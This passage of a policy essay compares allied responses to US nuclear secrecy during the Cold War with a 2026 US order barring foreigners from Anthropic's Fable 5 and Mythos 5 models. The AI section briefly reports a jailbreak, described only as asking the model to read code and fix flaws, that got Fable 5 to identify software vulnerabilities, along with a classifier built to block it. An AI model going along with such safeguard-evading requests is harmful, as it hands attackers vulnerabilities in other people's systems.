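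Nixon believed a more effective French force served American interests, and de Gaulle's resignation in 1969 had made relations easier. According to Space Daily, his officials also thought they could not stop the French program and might gain some influence by helping it. Kennedy had used a similar argument for selling Polaris to Britain.

American help began modestly, with a 1971 letter in which a US defense official offered to discuss nuclear safety but excluded all restricted data (text in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, Rogers 1971). Missile assistance followed. On June 1, 1973, according to summaries in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, Nixon offered wider cooperation to Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, without asking for political concessions in return.

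By that September American officials had drawn up six areas of assistance, listed in a memorandum from the Wilson Center. They included multiple warheads for a French missile, decoys to help missiles get past defenses, and the trigger for a hydrogen warhead. Only help with underground testing counted as positive assistance. On the trigger, the Americans would give "negative guidance," meaning that French scientists would describe their plans and the Americans would indicate when they were on the wrong track. Ullman compared it to a game of twenty questions. An expert can learn a good deal this way, since knowing which designs fail saves years of work and several tests.

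In the fall of 1975 the Pentagon had samples of French material for reentry vehicles and a chance to expose them to an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, recommended running the test without telling the French. They admitted that an overenthusiastic official might pass on the result, and that France needed only a simple confirmation that the material worked. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, approved the test.

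The same memorandum dealt with the CDC 7600. Kissinger had told the French he would consider their request sympathetically, but officials were still applying the 1964 order, and IBM complained that they had discouraged it from a similar sale. Kissinger did not approve the export then. In May 1976, he argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that refusing would offend France and slow its program somewhat but could not stop it. He recommended an exception.

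After Ullman's article appeared, the White House insisted that the cooperation had been lawful and "confidential" rather than covert, citing the 1961 agreement and a 1985 amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. This defense is weakest for negative guidance, because telling a designer which ideas are wrong conveys design information, however it is phrased. But officials did take the law seriously. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) shows that in November 1975 they refused one French request for warhead help because of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act limited what France received and made the cooperation more awkward, but a president who wanted to help could find ways around it.

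### Cost and freedom, compared with Britain

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | 1952 | 1960 |
| First fully successful hydrogen bomb test | 1957 | 1968 |
| First missile submarine in service | 1968 | About 1971 |
| Submarine missiles | American | French |
| American help with warheads | By treaty since 1958 | Limited and secret, from the early 1970s |
| Role in NATO | Assigned to NATO, except when supreme national interests are at stake | Outside NATO's military command from 1966 |

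France's independent nuclear force was slow and expensive to build. A French Foreign Ministry note published by the Wilson Center (1960) warned that a few dozen atomic bombs on short-range Mirage IV aircraft would cost hundreds of billions of francs. Missiles able to threaten Moscow would take another eight to ten years and 500 billion more. The Wilson Center converts that sum to about $100 billion, which cannot be right because it exceeds France's annual output at the time. The note presumably used old francs, which France had just replaced at a hundred to one, so the missiles would have cost about $1 billion. Britain expected to save about $800 million in research and development by buying Polaris. The two figures cover different weapons, but they suggest how much France had to spend to develop its own.

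France also spread its effort across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, a choice that Billaud later thought wasteful. Its first submarines carried bulky fission warheads, which France replaced with hydrogen warheads only in 1976, well over a decade after Britain had acquired such weapons.

In return France was much harder to pressure. De Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command in 1966 and ordered American troops to leave, and he did not have to worry that this would leave his missiles without servicing. The Mirage IV still needed American-built tanker aircraft to reach distant targets, and French designers kept asking for American computers. But by the 1970s American help could only improve French weapons or bring them into service sooner, whereas withdrawing American help from Britain could eventually have put the British missile force out of action.

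## What other allies did, and what comparative studies find

Britain, France and Canada faced the same American secrecy and made three different choices, so their cases cannot show how allies usually respond. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Among the NATO allies, only Britain and France went on to build a bomb.

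### The three-country bomb of 1957 and 1958

In July 1956 rumors spread that Eisenhower's government would cut the US Army by a third. West German leaders feared losing the American troops who defended them, and in 1957 they joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. By working in France, West Germany could get around its 1954 promise not to make atomic weapons on its own territory. In April 1958 the three governments agreed to fund an enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 percent and Italy 10 percent.

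American secrecy about enrichment made the plant necessary, but on the German side the fear of losing troops seems to have prompted the project.

France's joint nuclear weapons project with West Germany lasted only a few months. Some French officials worried that it would upset Washington, since they still hoped for American help with France's own program. De Gaulle canceled the project soon after he returned to power, because he wanted France to arm only itself and distrusted West Germany. The project was probably the closest West Germany came to a share in a bomb.

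### What Washington offered instead of national bombs

American governments eventually settled on a bargain in which the United States would protect its allies with its nuclear weapons and the allies would promise not to acquire their own. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes this bargain as a central part of how American governments have managed their alliances. In Europe, American officials proposed three arrangements to make the protection more credible.

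| Arrangement | What allies would get | Control of the warheads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads on allied soil | Weapons, training and a wartime role in using them | American custody | Began in the 1950s and continues on a smaller scale |
| Multilateral Force | A share in a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries | Joint, with an American veto | Abandoned in the mid-1960s |
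| Nuclear Planning Group | Regular talks among defense ministers about nuclear plans | Unchanged | Created in 1966 and still meets |

Stationing American warheads in allied countries did not end the allies' interest in having their own. West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a treaty guarantee and soldiers with physical access to American warheads, but its leaders still wanted to keep the nuclear option open. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, find that an alliance with a nuclear power does more to prevent armed conflict than stationing the weapons locally. Their finding concerns attacks on allies rather than allies' own bomb programs, but it suggests that the warheads added less protection than might be expected.

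The Multilateral Force failed and probably did some harm. According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, President Lyndon Johnson's decision to abandon it seems to have weakened West Germany's confidence in American promises, and its government again showed interest in nuclear weapons. Offering an ally a share of control and then withdrawing the offer may be worse than never making it.

The Nuclear Planning Group probably worked best. It gave West Germany a regular voice in nuclear planning without giving it a bomb, and it took little to maintain. Badalassi and Gloriant note that West Germany was cooperating more closely on strategy with the United States and Britain just as France was leaving NATO's military command.

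It is harder to say why West Germany finally renounced the bomb. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of the country from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy argues that security guarantees were not enough and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon West Germany. Lanoszka thinks the effect of these threats is overstated and gives more weight to domestic politics and prestige. The timing partly supports this view, because West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, about five weeks after Willy Brandt's new government took office. By then American pressure had probably left West Germany few alternatives, and the change of government brought the signature sooner.

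Norway needed much less persuading. It bordered the Soviet Union but refused to host American bases or nuclear weapons in peacetime, and its military leaders considered a Norwegian bomb only briefly. Its difficult terrain made a Soviet invasion less likely, and the government wanted to reassure Moscow. A written guarantee was enough for Norway, though it might not have been enough for a country in West Germany's position.

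### Australia's attempts

Australia had a security treaty with the United States but no American combat forces on its territory, and it wanted a firmer commitment. Between 1956 and 1963 it tried unsuccessfully to get tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from Britain. After 1958 Britain could not pass on American weapon information without American consent, which would have complicated any sale of its newer designs.

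Australia then considered making its own nuclear weapons. In 1964 China tested a bomb, and in January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia. John Gorton, who became prime minister that month, supported an Australian bomb. His government planned a 500-megawatt power reactor that could also have made plutonium, and it secretly agreed to cooperate with France on nuclear matters. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Gorton insisted that the treaty was "not binding on us until it is ratified."

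Gorton lost the leadership of his party, which then lost power to the Labor Party. Labor favored disarmament and wanted to spend money on universal health care and free university education. It ratified the treaty in 1973. Lanoszka finds no sign that American pressure caused this decision. The United States was leaving Vietnam and improving relations with China at the time, so Australia's fear of abandonment should have been growing. That fear explains Australia's initial interest in a bomb much better than it explains the later loss of interest.

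### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began its weapons program after President Nixon unexpectedly announced that he would withdraw an American division. It already had a treaty with the United States, and American nuclear weapons were stationed on its soil. Even so, in 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that protection. The guarantee was evidently much clearer to American officials than to some of the people it covered.

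Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. South Korea, which depended heavily on American trade and technology, gave way. But President Carter's plan to withdraw all American ground troops soon caused new alarm about South Korea's intentions, and the country broke international rules on nuclear material again in the early 1980s.

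The political scientist Etel Solingen has argued that South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, gave up the weapons program to protect an economy built on exports. Lanoszka finds little evidence that economic goals mattered more to Park than the alliance. The two explanations are hard to separate because South Korea relied on the United States for both its security and much of its economic growth.

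Taiwan was even more persistent. It started a weapons program in 1967, three years after the Chinese test, and bought a reactor from Canada that could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year. In 1973 the United States persuaded West Germany to stop a company from selling Taiwan a plant to extract the plutonium. In late 1974 CIA analysts concluded that Taiwan was developing its nuclear program with weapons "clearly in mind" and could make a weapon in about five years.

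Taiwan repeatedly promised to stop its nuclear weapons work, but American officials kept finding new activity. In 1978 they shut down a secret uranium enrichment program. In the 1980s Taiwan started building another facility where it could extract plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected and told the Americans, who then forced Taiwan to close its heavy-water reactor by threatening to stop supplying heavy water. Lanoszka argues that success depended more on intelligence than on the threat of sanctions. Both were probably necessary, since the Americans needed some means of pressure to act on what they learned.

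### Do guarantees, threats or sanctions restrain allies?

Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Twelve of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway during the Cold War, according to a count in Gerzhoy's article that Miller repeats in a review. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in danger wants a bomb as insurance because it can never be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally continues its program and promise to stay if the ally stops. The threat works best against an ally that depends heavily on the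 protector's forces.

Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, a threat of abandonment should make it want the bomb more. Gerzhoy's answer is the promise to stay, but Miller finds it unclear how many troops or how much consultation would make such a promise convincing. Lanoszka thinks that economic and technological pressure works better, and that alliances are more useful for keeping a state from starting a program than for making it stop.

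In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) offer a more general theory and test it in detailed studies of sixteen countries. They argue that a state gets the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the added security is worth the cost, and it has the opportunity if its enemies cannot credibly threaten to attack before the bomb is ready. An ally's protection can make a state less willing by reducing its need for a bomb, but it can also increase the state's opportunity by discouraging enemies from attacking the program.

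The theory predicts that weak and strong allies will respond differently to pressure. A state much weaker than its enemies depends on its protector, so threats to withdraw protection can stop its nuclear program. A stronger state could continue alone, and only a better security guarantee will persuade it to give up its program. Taiwan and South Korea fit the prediction about weak allies fairly well, though both required close monitoring.

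West Germany fits this theory less well. Miller objects that the United States shared West Germany's only serious enemy and gave it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, so by this theory West Germany should not have wanted a bomb. Debs and Monteiro could reply that West German leaders doubted the commitment would last. But if researchers infer such doubts from a state's interest in nuclear weapons, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

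Britain, which is not among the sixteen countries, is also a difficult case for the theory. Debs and Monteiro argue that no state has acquired the bomb without seeing its surroundings as highly threatening. Attlee's military chiefs did fear a future war with the Soviet Union, but Gowing describes the decision to build the bomb as almost instinctive, which does not fit this claim.

Miller's own study, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), covers countries from 1950 to 2000 and examines South Korea and Taiwan more closely. Since Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting new programs but have not halted those already under way. Governments that depend on the United States do not start programs because they expect to be punished. The sanctions that the United States actually imposes usually fail because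 they fall mostly on isolated governments with little to lose.

Taiwan's secret enrichment work raises some doubt about this, because American officials discovered it within a year of a new sanctions law taking effect in August 1977. The reviewers in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, mostly accept Miller's case that sanctions are effective, which he later developed in a book. But reviewer Julia Macdonald notes that the countries that sold nuclear equipment also began to restrict their exports in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of American policy hard to isolate. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to limit the spread of the bomb.

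### How much withholding help achieves

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied how nuclear help from abroad affected 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He counted only sensitive help: weapon designs, large amounts of fissile material, or plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. His model estimated how much each factor changes a country's risk of acquiring its first nuclear weapon over time.

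Sensitive nuclear help raised the risk that a country would build a bomb by about 700 percent. When Kroenig compared only countries that were otherwise similar, the increase was more than 1,200 percent. A fairly modest level of industry mattered even more, raising the risk about thirtyfold. Withholding help therefore makes a bomb less likely, but an industrial country such as Britain or France has a good chance of building one without it.

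The effect of alliances was much less certain. An alliance with a nuclear power lowered the estimated risk by about 83 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval ran from roughly 5 to 97 percent. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programs, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence, but it fits Lanoszka's view that alliances are better at preventing programs than at ending them.

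Kroenig's list of suppliers also shows a weakness in American exclusivity. France gave sensitive help to five of the twelve countries that received it, Italy helped Iraq, and West Germany helped Brazil. The United States had refused to share its weapon designs and enrichment technology with these allies, but it could not easily control whom they helped once they had developed some of their own.

### What the evidence allows

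No ally had full access to American weapon information between 1946 and 1958, so researchers cannot compare allies that the United States excluded with allies it did not. The United States excluded Norway and Canada as well as Britain and France, so exclusion alone cannot explain why their choices differed. Changes in the danger an ally faced, or in the number of American troops nearby, match the timing of allied programs better. Denial alone probably leads few allies to build a bomb, though it can make an ally that already wants one more determined to control every part of it.

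Denial has a better record when combined with a credible security guarantee. Most allies that were given a guarantee but denied nuclear help never built nuclear weapons. But several explored the possibility, and the United States often needed economic pressure, good intelligence or the cooperation of other suppliers to stop them. The guarantee seems to have helped most when the ally had not yet started.

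These conclusions rest on very few cases, since only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied and only three of them had received sensitive help. He got similar results when he removed those three from the analysis one at a time, but nine cases are too few to separate the effects of danger, industry, alliances and domestic politics with much confidence. Bell (2016), in *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, finds that statistical models of this kind predict little better than a very simple one. A weak correlation in such data also does not prove that a factor is unimportant.

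The way the United States chose which allies to protect or pressure may also distort the evidence. It gave some of its strongest guarantees to the allies in the most danger, and those allies had the most reason to want a bomb, so a simple comparison may make guarantees look less effective than they are. It pushed South Korea hard when the country's program was an easy target, but did not push Japan as hard as it could have. Looking only at the cases where it applied pressure may therefore make pressure look more effective than it is.

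Taiwan is the closest example of an ally that lost its guarantee but remained under a ban. The United States ended their defense treaty in 1979, and in the following decade Taiwan resumed work on extracting plutonium. Taiwan had done secret nuclear work while the treaty was in force, so losing the guarantee did not start its program, though it may have prolonged it.

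## The American order of June 2026 barring foreigners from two AI models, and how allies responded

On June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations used Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from both models, with no exception for allies.

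A model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Many potential defenders were abroad. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water services, according to a Reuters report by Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

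### The events of June 12

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," but did not say what the threat was. Anthropic did not comply, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

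The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not US permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Allies therefore lost the newest American AI for a time but could still use Anthropic's older models, including those that had been its best a few weeks earlier.

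### Can using a model be an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technology need an export license. It normally does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The bureau had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, but never to stop people from using an AI model already on the market.

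The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those services. But nobody had used this regulation to require a license for every foreigner, and it is hard to see how the rule applied to a British hospital.

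It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in London uses Fable, the question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run, stay on the servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

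The government's best reply is that a chatbot's answers make distillation possible, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that American rules do not restrict showing a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release. This seems right under the rules as written, though distillation is probably a more serious leak than the officials who wrote them had in mind.

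Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked the department to explain its legal authority and technical evidence, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

The order also fit awkwardly with the administration's own policy. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that invited companies to show the government advanced models up to 30 days before release, and expressly stated that this did not create a licensing requirement.

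### The two sides' accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account that weekend. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

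In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, and acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but it had only about a day between Jassy's call and the order in which to evaluate Amazon's findings.

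Officials were also worried about China. The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened (*They screwed us*, Axios, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

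Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, set out the company's main objections. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models on these grounds would therefore halt new releases across the industry. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

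Two weeks later Anthropic published test results in which several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the results. If the results are correct, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

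The government had a stronger case for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and Anthropic itself considered attractive to attackers. But access to Mythos 5 was already limited to selected organizations, so an order covering only that model would have affected far fewer people.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the government made the dispute worse. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection with the June order, but officials complained to Axios at length about the company's attitude, and a source familiar with their thinking said the dispute might end once everyone felt "safe, secure and happy." The security concern was probably genuine, but haste and irritation did much to make the order so extraordinarily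 broad. None of the stated reasons concerned the conduct of Britain, Canada or the European Union.

### The partial release and the end of the controls

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, all of them American. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it, so a British engineer at a listed company regained access before the British government did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The restrictions on Fable remained in place.

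That week OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The restrictions now extended beyond Anthropic, which officials disliked.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing power for official tests.

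Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, telling Anthropic in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that it no longer needed a license to export them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners and for American organizations beyond the approved list.

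The administration kept the power it had used. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June 2 executive order. An official had also told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the president's description of the review as voluntary.

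### Britain's request for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt British nationals and companies. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. Another official called an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, "completely illogical," according to a New York Post story reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Both officials spoke anonymously, but Britain did not get its exemption.

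The official argued that the United States was trying to make the models safe for all users, so it made no sense to let some foreigners back in before the flaw was fixed. That is a reasonable argument against exempting some foreigners, but a jailbreak works just as well for Americans, so it also counts against an order that applied only to foreigners. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any relaxation was more likely to be global, which proved correct for Fable.

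Britain's AI Security Institute, alongside the US government, had helped to make Fable safer by testing its safeguards before the release, but the order made no exception for it. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was switched off. They had had it for only three days, so the immediate harm was probably small. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, was more concerned that if such cutoffs became frequent, British companies that build their products on American models would always be a step behind their American competitors.

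### The European Union and Canada

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the EU lost that access when the order came days later. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access once the controls ended. On July 1, however, a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic. In the meantime, the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a partial substitute from OpenAI, another American company.

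French politicians reacted most sharply. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans would not buy models from American companies if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). But Macron was negotiating with those companies for access that same day.

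Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying on June 14 that "nobody's done anything wrong" and blaming the situation on relying too heavily on certain models. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he adds that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify." He was arguing for more suppliers, which is cheaper than a fully national program and may be enough for a country that mainly wants to avoid depending on one company. It would not help much if all the suppliers were American and Washington restricted them together.

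### "Trusted partners" at the G7

The G7 leaders were due to meet at Evian, in France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on June 15, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. A diplomatic source told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be either countries or companies. If Washington approved companies one at a time, an allied government would have no claim of its own to access, and a bank in Frankfurt might have access while the German cybersecurity agency did not.

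Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led a discussion of the idea on June 17 with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also proposed an American-led coalition on AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, asked for "broad and inclusive" access, almost the opposite of a list of trusted partners.

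The talks may have helped the companies more than the allies. After meeting Amodei at the summit, Trump said he no longer regarded Anthropic as a national security threat, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. Yet the partners approved nine days later were all American.

### Sovereign AI before and after the order

The order brought new calls for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state controls and no foreign government can switch off. Allied governments had been funding it for some time, so the order cannot have caused their main programs.

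| Ally | Announced | Plan before the order | Money and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | December 2024 | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, to build and subsidize computing capacity | C$2 billion over five years |
| European Union | February 2025 | InvestAI, including "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | €200 billion hoped for, including €20 billion for the gigafactories |
| France | February 2025 | Data centers and other AI projects | €109 billion, mostly private and much of it foreign |
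| Britain | January and June 2025 | Twentyfold growth in public computing capacity by 2030, and a Sovereign AI Unit | About £2 billion, including up to £500 million for the unit |
| South Korea | August 2025 | Five teams competing to build national models | About 530 billion won ($390 million) |
| Japan | December 2025 | Support for a new company to build a large domestic model | About ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) over five years |

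These sums are hard to compare because the European and French totals are mostly investment that governments hoped to attract, while the Canadian and British figures are public money. Only the Japanese and South Korean plans in the table were mainly for building a national model, and both were small beside the American companies' resources. DW reported in June that bankers expected Anthropic's planned share sale to raise between $30 billion and $60 billion, at least five times what Japan meant to spend over five years.

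Even with more data centers on their soil, allies would still depend on the United States. Most of the centers would use chips designed by American companies. South Korea, for example, arranged in October 2025 to obtain more than 260,000 from Nvidia. Some centers will belong to projects with American developers, such as OpenAI's in Norway. An American order could still cut off new chips or the models running on them. But a country with its own capacity could at least run a model whose weights it already held, which no British user of Fable could do in June.

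Allied governments mostly negotiated during the 18 days of the controls. In late June, the EU and several European governments also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* puts the number of participating governments at 24. The Europeans were tying themselves more closely to American supply chains while Washington was shutting them out of American models. That makes sense if they thought they could not replace the United States soon, and it suggests that the angrier speeches did not reliably reflect policy.

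By July 1 an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The Commission insisted that its AI legislation was not up for negotiation.

Other responses were still proposals. Clemens Fuest, the president of the German economic institute ifo, called for more European data centers, chip factories and energy supply. He estimated that Europe controlled less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. In Britain, Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, wanted the government to put less weight on safety and more on building competitive AI. Carney's call to diversify came without a budget. Some people proposed that allies build a frontier model together.

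Eighteen days is too short to judge how allies will invest, since a large data center takes years to plan and build. Later spending announcements will also be hard to attribute to the order, because most governments already meant to spend more. A change in what they buy, such as a program moving from renting American models to training its own, would be better evidence.

### Access without a promise

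The end of the controls restored access to Fable but gave allies no right to keep it. Lutnick had addressed his letters to Anthropic, not to allied governments, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that Commerce could withdraw access again whenever it chose. The G7 discussion had produced an idea but no agreement. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help set the controls instead of having them imposed. A rule requiring such consultation would have given allies some warning in June, but not a veto.

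Relations between Anthropic and the administration continued to improve. In early September Lutnick told Axios that the company was "back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026), and the next day he introduced one of its founders, Tom Brown, to G20 ministers. Better relations made another sudden order against Anthropic less likely, but they gave the ministers no say over whether their countries would keep access to its models.

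## Does the nuclear case predict how allies will respond to exclusive AI control?

People who expect American AI restrictions to backfire usually argue that a capable ally, once excluded, will pay to build its own version, and that Washington will then lose both the ally's help and its own influence. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, Sofi (2026) makes this argument about the Genesis Mission, which opens federal supercomputers to selected partners for AI research. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all American. Sofi contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which brought allied scientists to Los Alamos, and regards every model allies must develop separately as duplicated effort. Woodward and Rogoyski, whose white paper is summarized in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national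 security question for the UK* (2026), similarly warn that the mere possibility of the United States denying the GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

The British nuclear record supports only part of this argument. Exclusion made the British program more independent, but it probably did not decide whether Britain built a bomb. The prediction for AI should therefore be narrower. An ally that already wants frontier AI for its own reasons will try to control more of it after being shut out.

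### Belfield's allied project

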